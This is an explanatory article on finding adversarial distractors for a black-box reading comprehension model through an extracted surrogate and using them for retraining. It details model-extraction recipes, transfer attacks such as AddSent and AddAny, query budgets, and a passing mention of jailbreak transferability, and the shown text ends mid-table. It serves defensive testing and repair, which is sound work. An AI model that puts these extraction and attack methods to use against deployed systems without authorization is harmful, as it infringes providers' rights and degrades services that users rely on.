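# Using attacks found on a surrogate model to repair a deployed black-box reading comprehension model

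## The task, the models and the repair loop

A reading comprehension model takes a passage of text and a question, and answers the question from the passage. Companies use these models on manuals, contracts and help pages. Some of the models' mistakes are easy to provoke. Adding one irrelevant sentence to the end of a passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

A tester who wants to find and fix these weaknesses may be unable to see the deployed model's inner workings. Often they can only send it questions and read its answers. One way around this is to build or choose a second model, the surrogate, which they can inspect or query cheaply. The tester searches for inputs that make the surrogate fail, then tries them on the deployed model. The inputs that make both models fail become training data for repairing the deployed model.

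### Questions, answers and scores

Much of the research on this subject uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the answers, collecting 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 articles. Every answer is a span, a continuous stretch of words from the passage. For example, one paragraph defines precipitation as condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity". A question asks what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to find the right sentence and see that "under" introduces a cause rather than a place.

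Two scores measure how well a model does. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer that a person gave. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let P be the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and R the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

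usually multiplied by 100.

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention a case in which one person answered "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the longer phrase is the reference and a model returns the shorter one. Without "the", the reference has four words. Both of the model's words appear in it, so P is 1, and they make up half of it, so R is 0.5. F1 is then 1 / 1.5, or about 67 out of 100, while exact match is 0. If a second person had written just "monsoon trough", both scores would be 100, because the scorer keeps the best result over all the reference answers to a question. It then averages over questions. People scored only 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1 on the SQuAD test set, mostly because of small disagreements like this one over where an answer begins and ends, so an F1 in the high eighties is about as good as a person's.

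### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail without changing the correct answer. The best-known case in reading comprehension comes from Jia and Liang (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They took a SQuAD passage in which John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, with a question asking for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. BiDAF, a neural network model of the period, answered "John Elway". When Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, the model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

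The added sentence is a distractor, which looks like an answer to the question but isn't one. Jia and Liang consider an altered passage valid only if a person reading it would still judge the original answer correct. They also require it to stay close to the original. They only appended text and did not change the question or the answer, so the altered passage was valid as long as the new text did not contradict the answer.

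Jia and Liang checked this in two ways. They inspected 100 distractors that had fooled BiDAF and found one invalid case, where their procedure had swapped "Muslim" for "Islamic" and produced a sentence that was relevant to the question. They also tested crowdworkers, who scored 92.6 F1 on the original passages and 89.2 with one randomly chosen distractor added. Human scores fell to 79.5 when they counted the worst result over up to five distractors per question. This lower score partly reflects ordinary mistakes, since five groups of people have five chances to make one. Only 27.3% of the new human errors came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% of the models' new errors.

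Validity matters more for repair than for attack. To retrain a model, a tester pairs each altered passage with the original answer and uses the pair as a training example. If the alteration changed the correct answer, the label is wrong, and the model learns to disregard evidence.

The Jeff Dean error is also a different kind of error from those that made adversarial examples famous. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures that any person would take for the same stop sign, one of which an image classifier labels a yield sign. Jia and Liang describe such a model as overly sensitive, because it reacts to a meaningless change. Reading comprehension models have the opposite fault, over-stability. They mistake a sentence that merely shares words with the question for one that answers it. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago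 in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" differ only in the name and the year, and an overly stable model treats them as the same fact.

Question length provides some evidence for this diagnosis. Jia and Liang made each distractor by changing at least one word of the question and turning the result into a statement, so a larger share of the words survives when the question is long. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of those BiDAF still answered correctly but only 11.8% of those it now got wrong, as one would expect of a model that matches words. Over-stability also makes the repair harder to design. Training can correct over-sensitivity by pushing a model to give the same output for neighboring inputs, but an over-stable model has to learn to respond to small differences, and only to the ones that matter.

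### Access, and why a surrogate helps

How a tester can search for distractors depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, they can read its weights (the numbers set by training), its gradients (how its output would change if its input or weights changed slightly) and the probability it gives to each possible answer. Black-box access only lets them send inputs and read answers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which has a separate heading for the transfer of attacks between models.

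Suppose a tester swaps one word in a distractor and the model still answers correctly. If the tester can see the model's probabilities, they might find that its confidence in the correct answer has dropped from 90% to 70%, so they would keep the swap and try another. A tester who sees only the answers can't tell that the swap helped. As Jia and Liang point out, the score of the top answer stays flat over many edits and then jumps, so it provides very little guidance for a search. Using a surrogate avoids this problem because the tester can read its probabilities at every step.

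The whole procedure has five steps.

1. Build a surrogate. The tester trains a model on the deployed model's own answers to chosen questions, a technique known to researchers as model extraction, or picks an existing model that behaves similarly.
2. Search the surrogate for failures. The tester adds or changes text in passages until the surrogate answers wrongly, while keeping the correct answer as it was.
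3. Confirm the failures. The tester sends each altered passage to the deployed model and keeps those that break it too. Some won't, because the surrogate is an imperfect copy and a search can exploit a quirk that only the copy has.
4. Retrain. Someone with the means to do so trains the deployed model further, or afresh, on a mix of ordinary examples and confirmed failures with their correct answers.
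5. Test the repair. The tester tries altered versions of the old attack, new attacks, and ordinary questions that the model used to get right.

*Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* (Nizar and Kobren, 2020) gives an example of such an attack. A passage on Warsaw's theaters names the Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre as the best example of "Polish monumental theatre", and the question asks which theater that was. With the words "theatre best monumental example was example theatre example land main" at the end of the passage, the model answered "land main", for an F1 of 0. Retraining would add this passage, including the gibberish, to the training data with the Bogusławski Theatre as its answer. The last step would then have to determine whether the model had become a better reader or had only learned to skip nonsense at the end of a passage.

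### Who can carry out which step

Only retraining requires more than queries and a computer to run the surrogate. The owner of the deployed model can do all five steps. A customer who can only send queries can build a surrogate, search it for attacks, confirm the failures and test any repair, but must report the failures to the owner or change something outside the model, such as the text that reaches it.

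A customer of a fine-tuning service falls between these two cases. The service trains a provider's model further on the customer's own examples. Google Cloud lists extractive question answering, in which the answer is a piece of the supplied text, among the uses of such tuning for its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The customer uploads them in a file and gets back an address for querying the tuned model. This access is enough for the retraining step, even though the customer never handles the weights.

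The provider decides which models a customer can fine-tune. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models, several of Meta's Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. Thinking Machines Lab sells a more flexible service, Tinker, in which customers supply their own data and training objective, as *One Year of Tinker* (2026) explains. OpenAI, by contrast, is restricting access. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and even active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model, after which a customer would have to redo the repair on a different model.

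Cost is one reason for an owner who holds the weights to use a surrogate anyway. One of Jia and Liang's searches can use thousands of queries on a single passage, so a thousand passages can take millions, and a small model answers them far more cheaply and quickly than a large one. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Gibson and Elmalaha, reports that a tuned model with 2 billion effective parameters at Airbnb matched the quality of frontier models at screening content for breaches of a pricing policy, in under 100 milliseconds and at roughly 1% of the cost. Acting as a surrogate for reading comprehension is harder than that classification task, because the small model must share the large model's mistakes as well as its quality, but the cost advantage carries over.

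Another reason to use a surrogate is that it allows independent testing. A team without the weights works under the same conditions as an outside attacker, and an owner can commission the test without handing over the model. However, surrogate attacks miss some failures. An attack that searches the deployed model directly usually does more damage than one carried over from a surrogate, so an owner with the resources for a direct search should probably run it as well.

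### Where the idea came from

Surrogates began as a tool for attackers. Papernot and colleagues wanted to show that an attacker could fool a commercial image classifier knowing only the labels it returned. They sent 150 images of handwritten digits to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind and trained their own network, the surrogate, on the returned labels. They then generated new images by shifting the old ones in the directions that most changed the surrogate's output, had MetaMind's classifier label them, and trained again, for six rounds in all. Finally, they altered test images to fool the surrogate and sent them to MetaMind's classifier, which got 84.24% of them wrong. Versions of the attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google caused error rates of 96.19% and 88.94%, respectively.

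The substitute classified only 81.20% of ordinary digits correctly, against about 95% for MetaMind's model. Another substitute, which began from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67.00%, yet images made on it still fooled MetaMind's model 78.72% of the time. Papernot and colleagues attribute this to the similar boundaries the two models draw between classes. A surrogate can be wrong often and still be useful if it errs on the same inputs as the target. It also doesn't have to be the same type of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a 2016 follow-up, reports that neural networks and logistic regression (a much simpler statistical method) could both serve as substitutes for every type of classifier tested except decision trees.

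Text is harder to alter subtly than images because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, as pixels can, and readers notice any change. Nizar and Kobren, who credit Papernot and colleagues as their inspiration, dealt with this by adding words to passages. They extracted a copy of a reading comprehension model, used the copy to search for distractors, and tried the results on the original. They also had a different stated purpose, "helping developers test and probe models for weaknesses before deployment". They broke down the effect of the attacks by type of answer (names, dates, places and so on) and suggested that this analysis could help others train more robust models.

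Nizar and Kobren carried out the repair loop up to confirming failures on the deployed model. They did not retrain the model on those failures, so their results do not show whether retraining would have repaired it. Evidence on that question has to come from related experiments with other models and often other attacks.

The original model and the copy were both versions of BERT, a language model that reads the passage and question together. It scores each word separately as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, then returns the span with the highest scores. Systems that answer from documents now mostly use large language models, which write an answer instead of selecting a span. The user supplies the documents, or a search retrieves them before the model replies.

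Distractors still mislead language models. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that they "easily lose their way in noisy contexts". In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a language model answered medical questions from retrieved passages. Its accuracy fell from 35.09% to 24.56% when adversarial passages were included, and to 22.81% when conflicting ones were. The adversarial result is probably closer to the Jeff Dean example, since a passage that conflicts with the correct answer might mislead a person too.

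Exact match and F1 suit large language models less well than they suit older systems. A large language model asked what makes precipitation fall may reply "Precipitation falls because of gravity". This is correct, but against the reference answer "gravity" it scores 0 on exact match and 33 on F1. Testers who use these measures need to ask for short answers or judge correctness some other way. Otherwise, many of the "failures" they find on the surrogate will be correct answers.

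## Building a surrogate and measuring how well it matches

A tester without a suitable model can train a surrogate by model extraction. The usual method for reading comprehension comes from *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019). The method requires no real questions and none of the deployed model's training data. Nizar and Kobren used it a year later to build the surrogate they attacked.

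### Making the queries

1. Make a passage. The tester takes a random paragraph from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, or strings random words together. In the random version, common words turn up more often than rare ones, as they do in Wikipedia, and the length matches that of a real paragraph.
2. Make a question. The tester picks between 5 and 15 words at random from the passage, puts a starter such as "What", "Where" or "According" in front of them, and adds a question mark.
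3. Send the passage and question to the deployed model and record its answer.
4. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on the passages, questions and answers, as if people had written them.

One of Nizar and Kobren's Wikipedia passages is about the video game Doom. They asked the deployed model "By 3D the became that released the cause total lexicon, the was Doom networks?", and it answered "multiplayer features". For a passage of random words, they asked "Where performance 04: drama. large looked?", and it answered "Republic".

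These questions have no correct answers, so it is surprising that a model can learn anything from them. Krishna and colleagues asked graduate students to answer some of the questions on which five separately trained versions of the deployed model all agreed. The students matched the models' answer exactly only 23% of the time on Wikipedia passages and 22% on random words, compared with 77% on real SQuAD questions. They said they had looked for names near words shared by the question and passage. Some of what the surrogate learns may therefore be word matching, the same habit that distractors exploit, but the students could not work out most of the answers.

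Small details of the recipe matter a good deal. Leaving out the starter word and question mark cut the surrogate's F1 from 86.1 to 81.7 with Wikipedia passages, and from 79.1 to 71.0 with random words. Ignoring word frequency when drawing random words lowered the score by about 8 points. Using SQuAD's own paragraphs instead of other Wikipedia text raised exact match by only one point, so a tester doesn't seem to need the passages the deployed model trained on.

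### Number of queries and cost

Krishna and colleagues sent 87,599 queries, the number of questions in the SQuAD training set. They estimated the cost at $115 from Google Cloud's prices for other language services, because Google had no question-answering service. The deployed model and the surrogate both started from BERT-large. The deployed model scored 90.6 F1 on SQuAD's development questions, which researchers hold back for evaluation. The surrogate scored 86.1 after training on Wikipedia passages and 79.1 after training on random words. Nizar and Kobren used the same number of queries but the smaller BERT-base for both models. On a sample of 1,000 questions, their deployed model scored 89.9, and their surrogates scored 83.6 with Wikipedia passages and 75.8 with random words.

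Krishna and colleagues also varied the budget, with these results:

| Budget | Approximate queries | F1, Wikipedia passages | F1, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1x | 8,800 | 72.4 | 60.6 |
| 0.2x | 17,500 | 79.6 | 68.5 |
| 0.5x | 43,800 | 83.8 | 75.8 |
| 1x | 87,600 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| 2x | 175,000 | 87.4 | 81.9 |
| 5x | 438,000 | 88.4 | 84.8 |
| 10x | 876,000 | 89.4 | 85.8 |

With Wikipedia passages, raising the query budget from 0.1x to 1x gains almost 14 points, and raising it from 1x to 10x gains about 3 more. Random words need roughly ten times as many queries to do as well as real paragraphs.

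Real questions work even better. A BERT-large model trained on a tenth of SQuAD's real questions scored 84.1, slightly more than the surrogate trained on five times as many made-up ones. The human answers that came with those real questions probably made little difference. When Krishna and colleagues trained QANet, an older type of network, on SQuAD's questions, it scored 79.6 F1 with the human answers and 79.5 with BERT's. An owner who has a log of users' questions should therefore use those first and make up questions only when the log runs out.

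### When the deployed model can decline to answer

The recipe works much worse on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset in which a third of the questions have no answer in the passage. A model trained on it learns to return nothing when it finds no answer. Nizar and Kobren's Wikipedia surrogate reached only 57.9 F1 on this version. The deployed model returned no answer to most of their made-up questions, so those questions showed little about how it picks answers.

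Krishna and colleagues measured the same problem. Their deployed model declined to answer 78.6% of the Wikipedia queries and 97.2% of the random ones. On questions that had answers, it scored 82.1 F1, against 67.6 for the Wikipedia surrogate and 26.6 for the random-word one. Nizar and Kobren suggest sending more queries, and Krishna and colleagues point out that the person building the surrogate can discard most of the unanswered ones. A language model told to decline when the passage lacks the answer would presumably decline gibberish questions too, which is another reason to prefer real questions.

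A service might also filter out such queries. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier that distinguished their Wikipedia queries from real SQuAD questions with 98.8% accuracy, and proposed that a service give random answers to any query the classifier flags. An outside tester could then train a surrogate partly on random answers without knowing it. An owner who commissions the test can turn the filter off.

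### Accuracy and agreement

So far the surrogates look good: 86.1 is not far below 90.6. But these scores measure how often the surrogate is right, and a tester needs to know whether it goes wrong where the deployed model does. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate the two. Let T(x) be the deployed model's answer to an input x, S(x) the surrogate's answer, and y the correct one. Then

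accuracy = Pr[S(x) = y], and agreement = Pr[S(x) = T(x)],

where x comes from some chosen set of inputs. (Jagielski and colleagues call agreement "fidelity".) For answers that are spans of text, a tester can replace exact equality with F1, scoring the surrogate's answer as if the deployed model's were the reference.

The goals of answering correctly and matching the deployed model conflict whenever the deployed model makes mistakes, because a perfect copy would repeat them. Suppose both models answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. If they give the same wrong answers to the same ten questions, agreement is 100%. With the same 90% accuracy, agreement falls to 80% if their mistakes are on different questions, and the surrogate's errors then don't help find the deployed model's.

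On ordinary development questions, Krishna and colleagues' Wikipedia surrogate had an agreement of 86.6 F1, next to an accuracy of 86.1. For the random-word surrogate, the figures were 78.1 and 79.1. In other words, the surrogates were about as close to the correct answers as to the model they were meant to copy. (The comparison slightly favors accuracy, since SQuAD often allows several reference answers and the deployed model gives only one.)

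The surrogates agreed with the deployed model far less on unusual inputs. On new queries made the same way as their training data, agreement was 59.2 for Wikipedia passages and 50.5 for random words. Attacks also rely on unusual inputs. A passage that ends in "theatre example land main" is at least as similar to these queries as to an ordinary SQuAD passage, so the 86.6 probably overstates how closely the surrogate will match the deployed model during a search.

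Chance in training also contributes to the disagreement on nonsense questions. Krishna and colleagues trained five models on the real SQuAD data with identical settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. All five scored between 90 and 90.5 F1. They agreed with one another at 90.4 on development questions, but at only 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random ones. The SQuAD data evidently does little to determine how a model answers nonsense questions, and much of that behavior depends on the seed. The surrogates agreed with the deployed model at 59.2 and 50.5 on these two kinds of query, more closely than the models trained on the real data agreed with each other, so extraction does seem to pass on some of the deployed model's peculiarities.

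Jagielski and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They extracted a classifier of clothing pictures ten times from the same set of labels. The resulting models agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of adversarial ones and 60.2% of images of random noise. Fixing every random seed raised these figures only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%, because graphics chips introduce tiny variations. Some of any surrogate's failures will therefore be accidents of its own training. Training two or three surrogates with different seeds is an easy way to spot these failures, since the surrogates will tend to disagree on them.

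The review *SoK* (2026), which covers attacks that exploit models' explanations of their outputs, recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries instead of reporting a final accuracy. It also warns that models with high agreement on ordinary test inputs can still differ on other inputs. For the repair loop, a sensible check would be to set aside a few hundred passages with distractors already added and count how often the surrogate and the deployed model give the same wrong answer. This requires only one query per passage to each model and measures something close to what the tester needs.

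### Choosing a surrogate for a language model

Krishna and colleagues tried several starting points for the surrogate. With BERT-large as the deployed model and Wikipedia queries, a BERT-base surrogate scored 81.2 F1 and a BERT-large one 86.1. XLNet-large, a stronger model of a different design, scored 89.2. QANet, which had no language-model pretraining, scored only 58.9. They concluded that starting from a strong pretrained model matters more than matching the deployed model's design. But these scores measure accuracy rather than agreement with the deployed model, so XLNet may have done better partly by not repeating BERT's mistakes.

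If the deployed model is a large language model, a tester can distill it into a smaller surrogate, or use a cheaper model from the same family or an unrelated open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download).

Distillation here is model extraction on a larger scale. *Model Leeching* (Birch, Hackett and colleagues, 2023) applied it to SQuAD, with ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo as the target. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), the tester puts each query into a task-specific prompt, collects the replies, and uses them to fine-tune a small model such as RoBERTa-Large, a close relative of BERT. The surrogate cost $50 in fees and scored 75% exact match and 87 F1 on SQuAD. Its answers were identical to ChatGPT's 73% of the time, so it too matched its target no more often than it matched the correct answers.

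Distillation methods differ more in how closely the surrogate agrees with the original model than in how accurate it is. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six methods in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, using 1,000 queries for each to distill a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one. Three methods tied at about 61% accuracy on standard tests. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on separate, open-ended prompts with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. Two of the three methods scored about 0.34, but the third, Model Leeching, scored only 0.07. Model Leeching trains the surrogate on just the bare answer extracted from each reply, so the surrogate never learns the large model's phrasing. This probably matters less in reading comprehension, where the bare answer is what counts.

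More queries didn't reliably help. When Liu and colleagues raised the budget from 100 to 10,000 queries, the simplest method, which trains directly on the large model's replies, kept roughly the same accuracy, but its agreement fell sharply at the largest budget. Another method, which generates follow-up questions, kept its agreement but lost accuracy. The steady gains that Krishna and colleagues saw with BERT may not carry over to language models, so a tester should measure agreement as the budget grows.

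A surrogate built from few queries can also be much less accurate than its target. In *Let Them Steal* (2026), surrogates built from 500 queries answered 58.3% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 78.0% for the target. *Yes, My LoRD* (2024) reports that copies of GPT-3.5-turbo easily learned skills specific to one domain but could do poorly on question answering that required extra knowledge. Reading comprehension should be easier to copy in this respect because the passage supplies the facts.

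The best argument for distillation is that it can make the surrogate's failures transfer to the target. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested prompts that get around a model's safety training. It found that distilling from a target made the surrogate more similar to it internally and increased the share of attacks that worked on both models. Those attacks are quite different from distractors, but internal similarity could plausibly help both kinds transfer.

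A cheaper model from the target's family can serve as the surrogate without any training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. It uses thousands of questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. The average was 42% on the larger leaderboard, where random guessing would give 13%, and 60% on the smaller one, compared with 33% for guessing. On the larger leaderboard, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. Two closely related Llama models on the smaller leaderboard picked the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

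On the smaller leaderboard, however, a shared company added only 2 points, and accurate models made similar mistakes regardless of who built them. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, despite having no publicly stated connection.

An unrelated model may still be useful as a surrogate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters are usually 0.1 to 0.3. Even very simple surrogates can be useful on some tasks. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), attacks made on logistic regression fooled language models about as often as attacks made on a much more flexible model.

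None of these experiments compares the three kinds of surrogate on reading comprehension with distractors. Kim and colleagues' models were answering ordinary questions, and the results with random seeds show how quickly agreement can drop on unusual inputs. It is probably most practical to try two or three existing models on the set-aside passages with distractors, and to use distillation only if none of them shares enough of the deployed model's wrong answers.

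A tester may not have permission to train a surrogate on the deployed model's outputs. Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on open-weight models, and caution that their benchmark "does not grant authorization to extract or imitate a model". They tell users to comply with model and data licenses, service terms and the law. Even a company that owns the application has to check the provider's terms if its deployed model is a fine-tuned version of a provider's model, because those terms may not allow training another model on its outputs. Using an existing model as the surrogate avoids that question, although the tester still has to send test inputs to the deployed model.

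### Repeated distillation around one input

All the surrogates above are trained once and then used for every passage. Some recent work on image classifiers instead builds a surrogate that only has to match the target near one image. Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024), in *Model Mimic Attack*, train a small surrogate on the target's outputs for a handful of images, including the one they want to attack. They search for a slightly altered version of that image that fools the surrogate, and try it on the target. If it fails there, they add the altered image and the target's output for it to the training data, retrain the surrogate to correct its error on that image, and repeat.

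Under certain assumptions, this process provably finds an image that fools both models after a finite number of rounds, but the proof doesn't give the number of rounds. It also requires the target's class probabilities, which a tester with only black-box access lacks. In experiments against a classifier of small images, a very small surrogate needed about 33 queries on average to produce a first success, and a larger surrogate needed 530. With only five starting images and five attacks generated per round, the small surrogate never succeeded.

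Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, extend the method to targets that return only a label, and put a limit on the number of rounds. Their search area shrinks as it goes. Each new attack must lie close to the previous failed one, within a distance of t times the last step, where t is slightly below 1. After n rounds, then, two successive attacks are at most tⁿδ apart, where δ is the size of the original search area. Suppose the surrogate's output changes by at most γ per unit of distance, and that the surrogate fits its training data with a margin of confidence ε. Once

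tⁿδγ ≤ ε, or equivalently n ≥ ln(δγ/ε) / ln(1/t),

the surrogate cannot give different labels to two successive attacks. But it has just learned the target's correct label for the previous one, so it must label the new one correctly too, and the new one is no attack at all. If the search always finds an attack on the surrogate, this is a contradiction, so some earlier attack must have fooled the target. With t at 0.99, the value they used, and δγ/ε at 10, for example, the limit would be 230 rounds.

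The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the search always succeeds against the surrogate. If the target has no adversarial examples near the image, a surrogate that keeps learning from the target will eventually have none within reach either. The theorem therefore can't show that a particular model is breakable. Chistyakova and Pautov say a tester can check this assumption in practice, and they list weakening it as future work. In their experiments, the method fooled the target on all 100 images in every setting, using an average of about 290 to 490 queries per image. Several rival methods without guarantees also succeeded every time, but they usually altered the images more.

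The guarantees don't extend directly to reading comprehension, because they depend on moving through the input space in ever smaller steps, and word swaps can't be made arbitrarily small. The method would also need 490 queries per passage, or 490,000 for 1,000 passages, which is more than five times as many as Krishna and colleagues used for a general surrogate. A tester could still borrow the basic idea and retrain the surrogate on distractors that failed against the deployed model. Krishna and colleagues tried something similar early on, using a model's gradients to choose word swaps that would make informative queries, and report "limited success".

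## Searching the surrogate for failures

Once the surrogate is ready, the tester needs text that makes the surrogate answer wrongly without changing the correct answer. Jia and Liang devised two ways to produce such text. AddSent follows fixed rules to rewrite the question as a misleading statement. AddAny searches for ten words that confuse the model, whether or not they make sense together. AddSent needs so few queries that a tester can run it directly on the deployed model, but AddAny needs a surrogate because it uses thousands of queries and the probability of each possible answer.

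### AddSent

Jia and Liang demonstrate AddSent on the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. Change the question. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. It replaces names and numbers with similar ones, using GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that related words end up close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
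2. Pick a fake answer. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and chose one fake answer for each. If the correct answer is a person, the fake one is "Jeff Dean". Here it is a proper noun that the software didn't recognize as any particular kind of name, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement. About 50 hand-written grammar rules convert questions to statements. The result here is "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
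4. Have people correct it. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three others discard versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

The changes in the first step keep the distractor valid. For example, a sentence about NBC's foreign distribution can't answer a question about ABC's domestic distribution. If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the passage as it is, because a statement built from the original question would give that question a false answer.

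Up to five sentences per question remain after the last step. AddSent tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks one at random and so needs no access to the model. On the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, AddSent lowered the average F1 from 75.7 to 31.3. AddOneSent lowered it to about 43, which is almost three quarters of the drop that AddSent caused. AddSent also worked on 12 models that Jia and Liang had not used while developing it. Across all 16 models, it lowered the average F1 from 75.4 to 36.4.

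AddSent failed more often when the question repeated a phrase from the passage. Of the questions that BiDAF still answered correctly under attack, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those the attack caused it to get wrong. A tester with a limited number of queries could therefore start with questions worded differently from the text that answers them.

AddSent's main limitation is that it uses the same 26 fake answers every time, so a retrained model can learn to reject them.

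### AddAny

AddAny starts by adding ten random words from the 1,000 most common in English to the end of the passage. It then goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 randomly chosen common words and every word of the question, leaving the other nine words unchanged, and keeps whichever word lowers the model's expected F1 the most.

Expected F1 is the average F1 of all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. If p(s) is the probability of answer s, and s* is the correct answer, then

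expected F1 = Σ p(s) · F1(s, s*),

where the sum runs over every span in the passage. Take the question about Warsaw's theaters from the first section, whose answer is "Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre". Suppose the surrogate gives that answer a probability of 0.5, the shorter "Bogusławski Theatre" 0.3, and the wrong answer "land main" 0.2. The shorter name has an F1 of 80, so expected F1 is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 0, or 74. A new word might change the probabilities to 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. Expected F1 is then 60. The surrogate's top answer is still correct, but the search has made progress and will keep the new word.

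The resulting text is gibberish, so it is unlikely to contradict the passage. Jia and Liang checked 100 cases that had fooled BiDAF and found no contradictions. AddAny was also much more damaging than AddSent, lowering the average F1 of the same four models to 6.7. Even a version limited to common words, with none taken specially from the question, lowered it to 46.1. Nizar and Kobren later ran AddAny directly on their BERT model, using its probabilities, and the model's F1 fell from 89.9 to 5.9.

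### The number of queries

AddAny's settings give an upper limit on its cost. The question about ABC has seven words, so the program tries up to 27 words at each position and makes up to 270 queries in one round of ten positions. Jia and Liang allow six rounds. If the first three fail, the program adds four new random starting sequences and works on all five for the remaining three rounds. The most it can use on this question is

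3 × 270 + 3 × 5 × 270 = 4,860 queries.

For a question of m words, the limit is 180 × (20 + m), or 5,400 queries when m is 10.

Searching for distractors for 1,000 questions would take 4.86 million queries, at 4,860 per question. That would cost about $6,400 at the rate behind Krishna and colleagues' estimate of $115 for 87,599 queries. Building a surrogate and then trying one finished distractor per question would take fewer than 89,000 queries to the deployed model.

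The actual difference is smaller because many searches succeed early and stop. Even if every search ended after a single round, 1,000 questions would still take 270,000 queries, three times as many as building the surrogate. At that rate, building a surrogate takes fewer queries than searching the deployed model directly once the test exceeds about 325 questions. For a shorter test, a direct search would take fewer queries if the deployed model revealed its probabilities, but black-box access does not provide them.

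### Why AddAny overfits the surrogate

AddAny stops as soon as the model's top answer has an F1 of 0, meaning it shares no words with the correct answer. This is reasonable when the tester is searching the model they want to break, but it works badly on a surrogate because the search stops at the first distractor that fools the surrogate, even if only barely.

Suppose a few more swaps in the Warsaw example raise the probability of "land main" to 0.41, while the full correct name has 0.40 and the shorter one 0.19. The surrogate now answers "land main" and the search ends. The deployed model's probabilities will differ slightly, and a shift of one or two percentage points would be enough for it to answer correctly. Nizar and Kobren compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data.

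Their solution is to keep searching until all of the surrogate's k most likely answers are wrong. If S_k is the set of those answers, the search stops when

max F1(s, s*) = 0, taken over all s in S_k.

When k is 1, this is AddAny's ordinary rule. When k is 3, the search in the Warsaw example would continue, because two of the three best answers still contain words from the correct one. If the search runs out of rounds before meeting the condition, it returns the distractor with the lowest expected F1 over the k best answers.

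A distractor that passes this test has pushed the correct answer, and every answer that overlaps with it, well down the surrogate's ranking. The deployed model would then have to differ from the surrogate by more than a point or two to answer correctly. But the test doesn't guarantee a large gap in probability, because a model that scores the start and end of an answer separately may rank "land main", "main" and "land" at the top, which are three versions of one wrong answer. A small k might therefore add little. Nizar and Kobren do not give the value they used, so a tester would have to try several values of k and see which distractors work best on the deployed model.

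The rule also makes searches longer, because they continue past distractors that would have met the ordinary rule. When the surrogate runs on the tester's own computer, the only drawback is the extra time.

### Results on 1,000 questions

Nizar and Kobren tested both stopping rules on 1,000 SQuAD questions. They used the two surrogates from the previous section, one trained on Wikipedia passages and the other on random words. They also ran AddSent on the deployed model, without the human corrections, so that every method was fully automatic.

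| Distractors | Surrogate's F1 | Deployed model's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None, Wikipedia surrogate | 83.6 | 89.9 |
| AddAny on Wikipedia surrogate, ordinary rule | 9.7 | 68.3 |
| AddAny on Wikipedia surrogate, k-best rule | 10.9 | 42.4 |
| None, random-word surrogate | 75.8 | 89.9 |
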